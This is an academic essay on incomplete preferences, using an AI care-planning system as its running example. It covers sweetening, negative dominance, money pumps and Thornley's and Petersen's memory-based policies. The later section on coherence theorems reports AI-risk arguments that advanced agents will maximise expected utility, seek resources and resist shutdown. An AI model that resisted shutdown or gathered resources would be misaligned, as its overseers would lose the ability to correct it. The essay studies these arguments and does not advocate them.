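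This rule suits a machine that makes repeated changes to the same thing. Each change is a strict improvement, so the system will never replace A with B and then B with A−. However, it may miss improvements. If the patient can reach A+ only by switching to B first, a system that considers one step at a time will leave her on A. Policies that keep a record of refused options are less rigid. The rule also gives no guidance for a new patient unless the designers choose a default plan.

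**Picking at random.** A random choice requires only a random device and a list of acceptable options, but the result depends on which options are listed. Choosing A, B or C with equal probability gives expected scores of about (4.7, 4.7), which is worse on both objectives than a coin toss between A and B. The picks may look erratic, but picking at random doesn't make the set of acceptable options any less consistent.

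Danan's *Randomization vs. Selection* (2010) shows that an agent that systematically randomises between incomparable options can lose money over a series of decisions, and that it can avoid the loss by deliberately selecting one of them. In the care-plan example, suppose the patient is on A and the system tosses a coin whenever it has a gap between her current plan and a new one. The system is offered B, then A−. It has a one-half chance of switching to B and, if it does, a one-half chance of then switching to A−. The patient therefore has a one-quarter chance of ending up on A−, which is worse than A on both objectives.

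Randomising is safer across separate cases than within one. A clinic with a hundred new patients could toss a coin once for each and keep to the result. Average scores would be about (5,5), compared with (4,4) if everyone got C. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2025) reports that explicit randomisation is becoming more common in areas like peer review and hiring, where evaluations are prone to error, but that current methods are ad hoc. The gap between A and B, however, isn't explained by errors in evaluation. *Random Decisions as Rational Decisions* (Shao, 2025) claims that random choice has a psychological benefit that other arbitrary methods lack. Even if that is true of people, it is no reason to build randomness into software.

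**Deferring.** The system could choose a plan only when one is best and otherwise pass the decision to someone else. This requires time and a person able to answer. If deferring counts as an option, the rule breaks contraction, because the system defers when the only plans are A and B but chooses A when B is withdrawn. The violation seems harmless, since B was the reason for deferring.

Deferral suits tentative incompleteness, as when a conversation with the patient might settle the choice between A and B. A machine that makes thousands of decisions would defer far too often under pure dominance, because that rule leaves the options unranked in almost every real trade-off. Narrowing the range of weights would reduce the number of deferrals. The system also needs a fallback rule for when nobody replies before a decision is due.

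**Committing.** On Chang's account, committing to one of two options on a par creates a new reason to choose it, while merely picking it does not. Someone who committed to a career has more reason to continue with it tomorrow than to switch, but someone who merely picked it has no such reason. To commit, an agent must be able to change what it has reason to do, and it must stand by the change.

The nearest equivalent is for the care-planning system to store a weight when it chooses and use that weight from then on. If it selects B and fixes the weight on health at 0.3, B scores 6.2, A+ scores 4.8 and A scores 3.8. Its later choices satisfy all three conditions on menus, and it won't drift from B to A−. Those choices conflict only with what it would have accepted before it fixed the weight, when A was as acceptable as B. This stability is useful in a long course of treatment, where switching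 back and forth is disruptive.

Storing a number probably doesn't give anyone a reason, though. Chang's account is plausible for careers because the person who commits is deciding what her own life will be about. If the system commits to a weight of 0.3, the patient has to live with a weight she didn't choose. The system could instead ask her which plan she is willing to commit to, and store a weight that fits her answer.

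## Incomparable outcomes under risk

A clinic rarely knows exactly how a care plan will turn out, so most of its choices are between lotteries. Hare (2010), in *Take the sugar*, introduced a problem about such choices that philosophers call *opaque sweetening*. Suppose the care-planning system has to choose between two options, each of which depends on the same toss of a fair coin:

| Option | Heads | Tails | Expected scores |
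|---|---|---|---|
| L | A+ (9,3) | B+ (3,9) | (6,6) |
| M | B (2,8) | A (8,2) | (5,5) |

L offers sweetened versions of the plans that M offers, and its expected scores are higher on both objectives. But if the coin lands heads, L yields A+ and M yields B, and if it lands tails, L yields B+ and M yields A. The system has a gap between the two plans in both cases, so it is certain before the toss that the system won't prefer the plan L yields to the one M would have yielded. Philosophers disagree about whether a rational agent must choose L anyway.

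### The case for requiring L

Suppose we swap M's plans, so that it yields A on heads and B on tails. L is then better than the swapped version whichever way the coin lands, because A+ dominates A and B+ dominates B. The swap doesn't change the chance of getting either plan, so it seems the system should be indifferent between M and the swapped version. By transitivity, it should prefer L to M.

In *Of marbles and matchsticks*, Lederman credits Ralf Bader with observing that L also *stochastically dominates* M. For every outcome, L offers at least as high a chance as M of something at least as preferred as that outcome, and for some outcome it offers a higher chance. For example, L offers a one-half chance of a plan at least as good as A+, while M offers none. Both cautious and adventurous agents can accept that they should prefer a stochastically dominant lottery, so the case for L doesn't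 depend on averaging scores.

The most doubtful step is the indifference between M and its swapped version. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, derive it from cases that involve no gaps. Let W be a plan at (0,0), which is worse than A and B on both objectives. They assume that when one plan is at least as good as another in every respect, the agent doesn't care which of them goes with heads and which with tails. This covers A and W, and also B and W. Now consider four lotteries over three equally likely states:

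| Lottery | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | A | B | W |
| G2 | W | B | A |
| G3 | B | W | A |
| G4 | B | A | W |

Each row swaps W with one other plan from the row above and leaves the remaining state unchanged. The *sure-thing principle*, a relative of independence, lets the agent ignore any state in which two lotteries yield the same plan. So the agent is indifferent between each lottery and the next, and by transitivity it is indifferent between G1 and G4. G1 and G4 yield the same plan in state 3, with A and B swapped in the other two states. The agent therefore doesn't care which side of a coin yields A and which yields B.

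This argument won't persuade everyone who wants to treat M as permissible. Lederman shows that the usual reason for permitting M already conflicts with independence, so people who accept that reason may be willing to give up the sure-thing principle too.

### The case for permitting M

According to a principle Hare called *recognition*, an agent may choose either of two options if it knows that, whatever the state, it would have no preference between their outcomes. Miriam Schoenfield defends a version of the principle, and so do Bales, Cohen and Handfield.

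One argument for it is that an agent may defer to its better-informed self. Once the coin has landed, the system will have no preference for L's plan, so it seems free to have no preference now. Francis and Gustafsson reply that we can't defer to every attitude we expect to have. Suppose one lottery yields A+ on heads and A on tails, and another yields A on heads and A+ on tails. Before the toss, the system should be indifferent between the lotteries, even though it knows that it will prefer one result to the other afterwards.

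Schoenfield argues that the point of choosing well is to get better outcomes. If we know that L won't bring a better outcome than M, she thinks requiring L amounts to caring about expected value for its own sake. Francis and Gustafsson answer that the system cares about outcomes because of their health and autonomy scores. On heads, L's plan is 7 points better than M's on health and 5 points worse on autonomy. On tails, it is 7 points better on autonomy and 5 points worse on health. Taken over both sides of the coin, L does better than M on each objective.

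We also can't treat incomparable outcomes as ties within each state. Suppose an agent prefers A+ to A, and B is incomparable to both. Take three equally likely states, where the first lottery yields A+, B and A in that order, the second yields A, A+ and B, and the third yields B, A and A+. The first lottery has a better outcome than the second in one state, and their outcomes are incomparable in the other two. The same is true of the second compared with the third, and of the third compared with the first. If incomparable outcomes counted as ties, the agent would therefore prefer the first lottery to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first, which is a cycle.

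Lederman's objection to recognition seems to deserve more weight than any of these, because it uses lotteries that each put only one objective at risk. Suppose one lottery keeps autonomy at 5 and yields a health score of 1 on heads or 9 on tails. Another keeps health at 5 and yields an autonomy score of 3 on heads or 9 on tails. Their average (health, autonomy) scores are (5,5) and (5,6), so an agent that is neutral about risk on each objective should prefer the autonomy lottery. But recognition permits choosing the health lottery, because (1,5) and (5,3) are incomparable on heads, and (9,5) and (5,9) are incomparable on tails.

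*Deferentialism*, the most developed theory that supports recognition, has even stranger results because it lets an agent apply a different admissible weight in each state. Suppose a treatment has an even chance of raising a patient's health score from 5 to 10 or lowering it to 4.9, and doesn't affect her autonomy. If health has a weight of 0.01 in the good case and 0.99 in the bad case, the gain counts for 0.05 and the loss for 0.099. The agent may therefore refuse the treatment, although only health is at stake and the possible gain is fifty times the possible loss.

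### Negative dominance

Someone who thinks the system must choose L can still doubt its other preferences between lotteries. For example, it prefers an even lottery between A and B, which averages (5,5), to C, at (4,4), although it prefers neither A nor B to C. This preference violates Lederman's principle of *negative dominance*, under which an agent should prefer one lottery to another only if it prefers some outcome of the first to some outcome of the second.

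Negative dominance allows a preference for L over M because the system prefers A+ to A, even though these plans result from different sides of the coin. It is therefore weaker than recognition, and it is consistent with preferring stochastically dominant lotteries.

Lederman's main argument for it is that a preference between lotteries needs an explanation. Some people prefer a lottery because they like gambling or are glad to let a coin decide for them. But if an agent cares only about the prizes, a preference for a lottery should come from a preference for one of its prizes. It would be bizarre for the system to have no preference among A, B and C but prefer a coin toss between A and B to C. The expected scores also leave out something that may matter. A toss between (8,8) and (2,2) has the same average as the toss between A and B, (5,5), but only the first could give the patient a high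 score on both objectives.

Francis and Gustafsson offer a counterexample to negative dominance in which the preferred option is a sure thing. A job pays $160,000 a year with 35 days of holiday. The alternative is a gamble with equal chances of $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days. The gamble averages $150,000 and 30 days, so someone who values both money and holiday linearly would presumably prefer the sure package. Negative dominance forbids this preference if she doesn't prefer the sure package to either of the gamble's possible outcomes.

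Negative dominance has the same effect in the clinic, where it limits preferences for safe compromises as much as preferences for gambles. Because a plan at (6,6) dominates neither A nor B, the system couldn't prefer it to a toss between them. A patient who dislikes the toss because she is bound to score 2 on something would find this hard to accept, since (6,6) would spare her that score.

### Why negative dominance conflicts with independence

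It might seem that we could keep negative dominance by refusing to average scores when a lottery's outcomes involve trade-offs. Lederman shows that this isn't enough. He assumes only that when a lottery's outcomes differ on a single objective, a risk-neutral agent is indifferent between the lottery and its average. With independence, this still leads to a preference for the toss:

1. The system is indifferent between C and an even lottery over (8,4) and (0,4), which differ only on health and average (4,4). It is also indifferent between C and an even lottery over (4,8) and (4,0), which differ only on autonomy.
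2. By independence, it is indifferent between C and an even mixture of these lotteries, which gives each of the four outcomes a chance of one quarter.
3. Now raise the autonomy score of (0,4) to 8 and the health score of (4,0) to 8. The improved lottery gives equal chances of (8,4), (0,8), (4,8) and (8,0), and the system prefers it to C.
4. The outcomes (0,8) and (4,8) differ only on health, and their average is plan B at (2,8). The outcomes (8,4) and (8,0) differ only on autonomy, and their average is plan A at (8,2). By independence, the system is indifferent between the improved lottery and an even lottery over A and B.

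By transitivity, the system prefers the toss between A and B to C, which violates negative dominance.

Negative dominance permits the preference in step 3, because (8,4) and (4,8) both dominate C. Step 4 replaces these outcomes with averages that don't dominate C. Whether the principle forbids a preference can therefore depend on how finely we describe the outcomes. This is awkward for a clinic, because a health score of 2 is usually an average over many possible results.

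*Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* shows that much weaker assumptions produce the same conflict. The agent may be averse to risk on each objective and accept some trade-offs between them. For example, if the weight on health must be between 0.25 and 0.75, the system still has a gap between C and each of A and B, and prefers the toss to C.

### Two patients and one coin

A further argument against incomparability doesn't use independence at all. Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *Share the Sugar*, set negative dominance against a principle about what is better for individuals. They discuss whole lives, but care plans can illustrate the argument. Suppose A and B are incomparable for each of two patients, Ana and Ben, and a coin toss decides which plans they get:

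| Lottery | Patient | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different plans | Ana | A | B |
| Different plans | Ben | B | A |
| Same plan | Ana | A+ | B |
| Same plan | Ben | A | B |

The same-plan lottery gives Ana an even chance of A+ or B instead of A or B, and Ben's chances are the same in both lotteries. The same-plan lottery is therefore better for Ana and equally good for Ben, so it seems better overall. Tarsney and colleagues call the principle behind this judgement *Personal Good*. It applies only when one lottery gives someone a stochastically dominant prospect and nobody a worse one, and each person's chance of existing is the same in both.

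For any pair of outcomes, one from each lottery, at least one patient has A or A+ in one outcome and B in the other. If outcomes that are incomparable for a patient are also incomparable overall, no outcome of the same-plan lottery is better than any outcome of the different-plans lottery. Negative dominance then implies that the same-plan lottery isn't better, which contradicts Personal Good.

The fact that Ana gains and Ben isn't worse off doesn't show that A+ for Ana and A for Ben is better than A for Ana and B for Ben. That inference treats Ben's gap as a tie, which leads to cycles between people just as it does between states. An egalitarian could instead reject Personal Good for considering each person's prospects separately and ignoring how equal the results will be. This position is coherent, but it means denying that the same-plan lottery is better even though Ana gains and Ben loses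 nothing.

The argument also applies to population ethics. Some philosophers hold that creating an extra person, at least one with a certain kind of life, makes the world neither better, worse, nor equally good. If we replace plan B with never existing, the same conflict arises. Tarsney and colleagues extend the argument from individuals to groups, so it also covers incomparability that comes from weighing total welfare against equality. The argument is therefore a problem for attempts to avoid Parfit's repugnant conclusion by treating some populations as incomparable.

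### The ways out

The main responses lead to different choices in three test cases:

| Approach | L or M | Toss between A and B, or C | Sure plan at (6,6), or the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete preferences with one fixed weight | L | Toss | (6,6) |
| Gaps, without negative dominance | L | Toss | (6,6) |
| Gaps, without independence | L | Either | Either |
| Gaps, with recognition | Either | Either | Either |

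Accepting completeness allows preferences to satisfy both independence and negative dominance. At any fixed weight, the agent prefers at least one of A and B to C, which explains why it prefers the toss. The drawback is that the designers must choose an exchange rate, even if no rate is correct.

Lederman considers the puzzle only limited evidence for completeness. If an agent knows that neither of two options is better and that nothing else is at stake, it's hard to see what reason it has to form a preference. The puzzle would therefore have to show that "better than" is itself complete. But Lederman suggests that "better" may express different relations for outcomes and for lotteries. Bundles of dollar bills have a clear order of value even if casino gambles don't. Similarly, difficulty in ranking lotteries may reveal little about their outcomes. The argument from Personal Good seems harder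 to set aside this way, because many people find what it implies about the lotteries obvious.

Lederman constructs a consistent theory that gives up independence. In this theory, an agent values a lottery at its average if it can rank all the lottery's outcomes against each other, and it always prefers stochastically dominant lotteries. This agent would choose L over M, but could choose either C or the toss.

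The theory doesn't explain why independence fails. People who reject independence because of Allais's example usually say that rationality permits risk aversion, but here even an agent that is neutral about risk on each objective would have to violate independence. Designers who gave up independence could no longer compare lotteries by checking expected utility at every admissible weight, since that method guarantees independence. Their system might also treat plan B as exactly as good as an even chance of (0,8) or (4,8), yet change its recommendation when one replaced the other inside a larger lottery. Giving up independence also wouldn't resolve the case of Ana and Ben unless the designers rejected Personal Good too.

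Tarsney and colleagues think rejecting negative dominance is the most natural response for someone committed to incomparability. It preserves independence, Personal Good and the multi-utility representation. It also rules out deferentialism, which they attribute to Schoenfield and to Bales, Cohen and Handfield, because anyone who accepts recognition must also accept negative dominance.

The drawback is that no preference for the prizes explains the preference for the lottery. The view that "better than" is vague can make this drawback less serious. On every way of making the term precise that fixes the relative weight of health and autonomy, the toss is better than C, and so is at least one of A and B. The toss is then definitely better than C, although it may be indefinite which plan makes it so. People who think that A and B are truly incomparable with C can't use this explanation, but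 they can appeal to the toss's higher expected scores on both health and autonomy.

This response fits the care-planning system as designed, and it seems to have the least serious drawbacks for a machine that makes many similar decisions. But suppose the system turns down C, tosses the coin and gets A. If someone offers C again, the system's preferences allow it to accept, as they would have if the toss had given B. It could therefore end up with C every time, despite having preferred the toss.

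## Whether agents with incomplete preferences can be exploited

A *money pump* is a series of offers, known in advance, that leads an agent to pay for something it could have kept for free. Philosophers use money pumps to argue that some preferences are irrational. Gustafsson begins with an academic whose preferences among three contracts form a cycle. The academic holds the contract for the full professorship. A dean charges him $20 to swap it for the assistant post, another $20 to swap that for the associate post, and a third $20 to swap back to the full professorship. He prefers each new contract to the last, but he ends up with his original contract and $60 less.

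An academic who knows about all the offers can avoid this. He sees that he would accept the third swap, so accepting the second would only bring him back to the full professorship at a cost. He prefers the assistant post to that, so he stops after the first swap.

Gustafsson therefore changes the order of the offers. The dean first asks for a small fee to leave the full professorship in place. If the academic refuses, the dean offers the associate post, and if he refuses that too, the assistant post. At the last step he would take the assistant post, which he prefers to the full professorship. So one step earlier he would take the associate post, which he prefers to the assistant post. His choice at the start is therefore between the associate post and the full professorship minus a fee. He prefers the second, so he pays the fee, although he could have kept the same contract for nothing by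 refusing every offer. This pump is *forcing*, because his preferences require him to go along with it.

### A money pump for preferential gaps

Chang suggested a pump for agents with incomplete preferences in 1997. In terms of the care plans, it has two steps:

1. The system can keep the patient on plan A, which scores (8,2) on health and autonomy, or move on.
2. If it moves on, it must choose between B at (2,8) and A− at (7,1).

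Because of its gaps, the system may move on and then choose A−, which is worse than A on both objectives.

This pump isn't forcing, and Gustafsson accepts that it would be a poor scheme for an exploiter. The agent might choose B at the second step, and the exploiter would then have swapped one plan for another without gaining anything. But he thinks the pump still reveals a mistake, because it is irrational to knowingly pay for what you could have kept for free. If the agent's beliefs and preferences are rational, at least one of its choices must be irrational.

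He argues that the mistake must be moving on, not the second choice. By the time of the second choice, plan A is no longer available, and a rational agent should consider only the options it can still reach, a principle he calls *decision-tree separability*. He adds that whether a choice is rational can't depend on what the agent later does, so moving on is irrational even if the agent would have chosen B.

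Under the resulting rule of caution, a system does not move on if doing so might leave it with something worse and can't leave it with something better. A system that follows this rule keeps plan A and escapes Chang's pump, but the rule exposes it to a longer pump, which is forcing. This pump needs two more plans, A−− at (6,0) and B− at (1,7).

| Step | Offer | If the system refuses | What a cautious system does |
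|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A− (7,1) | Goes to step 2 | Accepts |
| 2 | A−− (6,0) | Goes to step 3 | Either |
| 3 | B (2,8) | Goes to step 4 | Accepts |
| 4 | B− (1,7) | Keeps A (8,2) | Either |

We can work backwards from step 4, where the system might choose either B− or A because it has a gap between them. Refusing B at step 3 could therefore lead to B−, which is worse than B, or to A, which isn't better than B, so caution requires the system to accept B. Step 2 is then in effect a choice between A−− and B, which also have a gap, so the system might choose either. Refusing A− at step 1 could therefore lead to A−−, which is worse than A−, or to B, which isn't better than A−, so the system accepts A−. It could have kept A by refusing all four offers.

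The system accepts a worse plan to protect itself from its own later choices. Gustafsson doesn't think it matters that nobody is likely to make these four offers. He assumes that if preferences would force an agent to be irrational in even one possible situation, they are irrational in every situation, because rationality shouldn't depend on luck.

This argument also supports his arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity, which all assume completeness. His pump against cycles of strict preference doesn't assume it. His argument for continuity shows only that some agents would pay a fixed sum, such as a penny, to avoid any chance of some outcome, however small. Such an agent may be wasting its money, but it doesn't face a certain loss, so this argument isn't quite a money pump either.

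Without completeness, an agent can violate transitivity and still avoid a certain loss. Suppose an agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z but has a preferential gap between X and Z. She is offered a choice between X and Z, and she knows that if she takes Z, she can later pay a penny to swap it for Y and another penny to swap Y for X. She foresees that taking Z would leave her with X minus two pence, so she takes X and loses nothing. Her behaviour is still odd, because she would pay a penny for X to avoid the later offers, even though she might have been happy to take Z without them.

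### Remembering refused options

The philosopher Elliott Thornley replies that an agent with gaps in its preferences can avoid these pumps by never choosing an option if it strictly prefers one it has already turned down. In Chang's pump, a system that has given up A may choose B but not A−. The system does not prefer A− to B, so this policy does not require it to act against its preferences.

Thornley argues that the policy never requires an agent to act against its strict preferences. Suppose the agent turned down X and now has to choose between Y and Z:

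- The agent looked ahead when it turned down X. If Y and Z had both been worse than X, it would have taken X. So at least one of them isn't worse than X.
- Suppose Y is worse than X. The policy then tells the agent to choose Z.
- This would go against the agent's preferences only if Z were worse than Y. But then, by transitivity, Z would also be worse than X, and both options would be worse than X after all.

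The proof assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows in advance what offers it will receive, and that it can predict its own later choices. Money pump arguments usually make the last two assumptions because if an agent loses out by not knowing what was coming, we can blame its lack of information instead of its preferences.

The policy also defeats the four-step pump. If the system reaches step 4, it keeps A, because it has already turned down B and so can't choose B−. At step 3 it may therefore accept B or go on to A. At step 2 it can't choose A−−, because it has turned down A−. Refusing the first offer thus leads to A or B. Neither is worse than A−, and A is better, so the system has no reason to accept A−, even as protection against its later choices.

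An agent also needs foresight to avoid missing gains, as it does under Bewley's status quo rule. Suppose a system keeps a patient on treatment A when it could have moved her to B and then to A+. It misses a gain but hasn't broken the policy, because it never refused a direct offer of A+.

An agent that doesn't know which options it will have later may have to break the policy. Suppose the system moves a patient from A to B, and the clinic then unexpectedly runs out of the drug that B requires. The only plans left are A− and one that scores (1,1). Both are worse than A, so the policy forbids both, but the patient still needs a plan. The system should choose A−, and its designers need to allow for such cases.

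### Whether choices may depend on the past

Thornley's policy violates decision-tree separability. Suppose two patients each have a choice between B and A−. The first gave up A earlier, and the second never had the option of A. The policy requires B for the first patient and allows either for the second, although their remaining options are the same. Gustafsson objects that the lost chance of A is a sunk cost, which should make no difference.

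This objection seems weaker than it first appears, because an agent that follows Thornley's policy uses the past to decide only when its preferences don't settle the choice. Someone who commits the sunk-cost fallacy lets the past override her preferences, for example by sitting through a bad film because she paid for the ticket, even though she would rather leave.

The academic with cyclic preferences can't protect himself so easily. He could resolve to refuse all the dean's offers, but refusing the last one would mean keeping the full professorship when he strictly prefers the assistant post. Acting against a strict preference is a more serious drawback.

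Gustafsson could reply that an agent still needs a reason to follow the policy at the second step. At that point A− is no worse than B, and choosing B won't bring A back. If the agent may choose either, it is hard to explain why choosing A− would be irrational. A defender of gaps could say that the two choices are irrational together even though neither is irrational by itself, or that a rational agent has a reason to carry out a good plan it has begun. Both answers are controversial. The defender also can't simply treat "A− after giving up A" as a different outcome from A−, because Gustafsson argues that a rational agent must be indifferent between the two.

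But a designer doesn't need to settle this dispute. Software can follow a rule about past choices whether or not a perfectly rational agent would have a reason to, and keeping the record takes few resources. One practical risk is losing the record. If the patient moves to another clinic and her record isn't transferred, the new system could put her on A− even though she gave up A.

A possible series of offers that would exploit an agent with gaps in its preferences may be enough to show that rationality requires completeness. But to show that capable artificial agents *will have* complete preferences, we would need some reason to think that developers, training or the agents themselves will remove the gaps. It then matters how often such offers arise and how easily an agent can avoid losses without removing its gaps.

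### The dispute over coherence theorems

Many writers on AI risk have made the claim about artificial agents, usually by appealing to what they call *coherence theorems*. They argue that an agent that doesn't act as an expected utility maximiser is liable to choose strategies that are worse by its own standards than others available to it. They add that sufficiently advanced agents won't do this, and so will act as expected utility maximisers. Some also infer that such agents will seek resources and resist shutdown.

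In 2007, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early version of the argument, claiming to derive expected utility theory from the need to avoid vulnerabilities. Thornley objects that Omohundro overlooked completeness. Omohundro argued that an agent should avoid cycles and then assumed that its preferences put all options in a single order. The care-planning system has no cycles, but it still can't rank A and B.

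Thornley argues more generally that no theorem supports the claim as writers usually state it. The results they cite either assume completeness or concern something else:

| Result | What it shows | Why it doesn't rule out gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem | Preferences that satisfy the four axioms maximise expected utility | It assumes completeness |
| Savage's theorem and the Bolker–Jeffrey theorem | Similar, but they derive the agent's probabilities from its preferences | They assume completeness |
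| Dutch book arguments | Agents whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability will accept bets that guarantee a loss | They concern beliefs |
| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions work like probabilities | It concerns beliefs |
| The complete class theorem | A policy that no other policy dominates maximises expected utility for some set of probabilities | It assumes complete and transitive preferences |

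Critics have replied that every theorem has assumptions, and that a summary in plain English needn't list them all. They also point out that a theorem about money pumps is easy to prove. Suppose that for any two situations, an agent has a price it would pay to switch from one to the other, where a negative price means it demands payment. Suppose also that no round trip makes it pay more than it receives. Then if it would pay to go from the first situation to the second, and from the second to the third, it must demand payment to go from the third back to the first. Otherwise someone could profit by taking it through all three switches.

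This theorem shows that avoiding exploitation restricts an agent's preferences, but it doesn't rule out gaps. The woman who buys a $10 rain ticket below $4 and sells it above $6 has a gap between the ticket and $5. Her price for getting the ticket is $4 and her price for giving it up is −$6, so the prices for a round trip add up to −$2, and anyone who tried to exploit her this way would lose money. Her prices therefore satisfy the theorem even though her preferences are incomplete.

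The disagreement is therefore partly about words. Critics who think the summaries were acceptable still agree that the theorems don't show that an agent must, for any two options, either prefer one or be indifferent between them. This is a serious gap in the argument about AI, because completeness is one of the assumptions that most need defending.

### Agents as committees

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, originally thought that gaps in an agent's preferences were harmless. In *Why Subagents?*, he describes an agent that won't swap pepperoni pizza for mushroom, or mushroom for pepperoni. Nobody can exploit this agent by offering it swaps between the two, but no utility function over toppings describes its preferences.

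Wentworth proposes to model an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee of *subagents*. Each subagent has its own utility function and can veto any trade that lowers its utility. This is the unanimity rule from the multi-utility theorem. Wentworth was partly interested in financial markets, which may offer no free profits and still have no utility function of their own, because a market's behavior depends on how past trades have divided the wealth among its traders.

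Wentworth later changed his mind and, with David Lorell, argued that the members of such a committee can do better by making a contract. In the care-planning system, one member cares only about health and the other only about autonomy. Suppose 100 patients are on plan A and 50 on plan B. Each patient on A will get one offer to switch to B, and each patient on B one offer to switch to A+ at (9,3). The health member vetoes every switch from A to B, and the autonomy member vetoes every switch from B to A+, so no patient switches.

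Before the offers arrive, the members could agree to give up some of their vetoes. The autonomy member stops vetoing switches from B to A+. In return, the health member tosses a coin and, if it lands heads, stops vetoing switches from A to B. On average, 50 patients then move from A to B, and 50 move from B to A+:

| | On A | On B | On A+ | Total health | Total autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
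| Without the contract | 100 | 50 | 0 | 900 | 600 |
| With the contract (average) | 50 | 50 | 50 | 950 | 650 |

Both members gain. Without the coin, 100 patients would move to B and only 50 would leave it, which would be too great a loss for the health member. The members can choose odds that keep the expected number of patients on B the same, so the overall effect is a shift from A to A+.

The contract also completes, or nearly completes, the system's preferences among the three plans, so the members have in effect agreed on an exchange rate. If the coin lands heads, the system ranks A+ above B and B above A, as it would if it gave health a weight of 0.45 (A+ then scores 5.7, B 5.3 and A 4.7). If the coin lands tails, it ranks A+ above both A and B and doesn't switch between A and B. A weight of 0.5 describes this well enough, since it gives A and B 5 points each and A+ 6.

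Wentworth and Lorell claim that whenever an agent prefers one option to another and has a gap between each of these and a third, a contract can shift probability from the worse of the first two to the better. The sweetening test detects this same pattern. They also show that if no three options fit the pattern, a utility function can represent the agent's choices. They conclude that agents with gaps have an incentive to remove them.

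They present this as an informal argument and mention several limits. The members must have similar beliefs about which offers will arrive and be able to reach a bargain. The argument also fails if one of the switches can't happen. If plan B involves an irreversible operation, for example, nobody will get an offer to switch from B to A+, and the autonomy member has nothing to give in return.

Another difficulty is that none of the 150 patients moves to a plan that the system prefers to her original one. Some move from A to B and others from B to A+, and the system has a preferential gap between the two plans in both cases. The contract raises the totals by trading one patient's health against another's autonomy. To accept this, a clinic would need the principle from the case of Ana and Ben that a lottery can be better overall even though none of its outcomes is.

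### Whether the committee has to make a contract

Thornley replies that the loss comes from how the committee decides, not from its incomplete preferences. The members consider each trade in isolation and veto any that is worse in itself. They look ahead only when they make the contract. An agent that also looked ahead when it traded wouldn't need the contract. If the system planned for all 150 patients together, it could reject leaving everyone in place and choose an available plan with higher totals on both objectives, while its preferences stayed incomplete.

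He argues that if an agent can foresee a series of offers, it can avoid losses by planning, and if it can't foresee them, it doesn't know that it has missed anything, so it has no reason to change its preferences.

Wentworth and Lorell had pointed out that a designer might remove the gaps in an agent's preferences, and so might a training process that penalises poor results. The dilemma doesn't rule this out, even though a short-sighted agent won't remove the gaps itself. Thornley accepts this, but he points out that designers can also decide to keep the gaps.

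He adds that removing them helps only when some offers are more likely than others. Suppose a short-sighted system must choose between A and B. In some cases choosing B leads to A+, and in others choosing A leads to B+ at (3,9). Let *p* be the chance that the system chooses A. If the two kinds of case are equally likely, the chance of missing an improvement is 0.5*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*), which is 0.5 whatever *p* is. If the first kind makes up 60% of cases, always choosing B lowers the chance to 0.4. To lower it further, the designer must give the system foresight, which lets it avoid these losses without complete preferences.

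Wentworth answers that real agents rarely know which offers they will get, so small decision trees are a poor guide. Thornley responds that an agent can treat an uncertain series of offers as a lottery. Suppose the system can keep A or switch to B, and switching gives it a one-half chance of later being offered A+, which it would accept. Switching is then an even lottery between A+ and B, with expected scores of (5.5, 5.5). The system has a preferential gap between this lottery and A, which scores (8, 2), so it can keep A without acting against its preferences.

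Some critics still think keeping A is a mistake, because switching leads either to A+, which is better than A, or to B, which isn't worse. But a rule that required the system to switch for this reason would treat the gap between A and B as a tie, and such rules lead to cycles. Even the stricter principle that Francis and Gustafsson defend doesn't require the system to switch. Switching doesn't stochastically dominate keeping A, because it offers only a one-half chance of something at least as good as A, while keeping A guarantees it. The critics therefore need a principle that is stronger than stochastic dominance but doesn't produce cycles.

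### How far past choices narrow later ones

If an agent remembers what it has refused, each refusal may rule out some of its later options, and after enough choices it might behave as if its preferences were complete. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) studies this formally, using a rule similar to Thornley's policy called *dynamic strong maximality*. Under this rule, an agent chooses among the plans that are acceptable to it now, but excludes any that were strictly worse than another plan when both were still available.

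Petersen calls an agent *invulnerable* if it never accepts a sure loss or misses a sure gain. He proves that agents following the rule are invulnerable, under each of three standard accounts of how agents plan:

- *Naive* agents choose the plan that looks best at each step without asking whether they will stick to it. They are invulnerable when there is no uncertainty, and also when there is, provided that the chance of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards.
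- *Sophisticated* agents predict their own later choices and reason backwards. They are invulnerable even when those chances do depend on their plans. A version of maximality without memory doesn't guarantee this.
- *Resolute* agents adopt a plan and carry it out. They are invulnerable by construction, since they never adopt a plan that is worse than another they could have chosen.

The proofs assume only that the agent's preferences never form a cycle that includes a strict preference, which is weaker than full transitivity. The results are compatible with Gustafsson's four-step pump because the pump relies on decision-tree separability, which the rule violates by letting an agent take account of options it no longer has.

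Petersen then considers whether the rule completes the agent's preferences in practice. He likens an agent that knows its options to a hungry, thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up. But it could just as well have gone to the water, so its direction doesn't show that it prefers hay.

A critic replied that the agent still completes its preferences this way, but does so at the start. It picks a plan arbitrarily and from then on acts as though it had complete preferences that fit the plan. For some purposes, including shutdown, the agent's behavior may matter more than the options it had at the start.

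The critic seems right about a single series of choices. If the care-planning system gives a patient B instead of A+ and later refuses to switch her to A, an observer could explain both choices by a low weight on health. But a system with a fixed weight of 0.3 would choose B over A+ for every patient, while one with a gap in its preferences could choose A+ for the next. A gap can also show in the choices for one patient, if the system swaps A for B, then B for A, and then declines B+. An agent that made the first two swaps out of indifference would have accepted B+.

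The agent may also face options it hadn't thought of. Suppose it chooses B over A+ and then unexpectedly faces a choice between B and plan A. It has turned down A+, which is better than A, so it must keep B, even though it has a gap between A and B. Petersen proves that this doesn't happen if the unexpected choices involve only options the agent already knew about. When new options appear, an agent with transitive preferences can still choose freely between options if it has a gap between them and prefers no other option to either. If A+ and B+ are the best plans there are, the agent can always choose either one, whatever it has turned down before.

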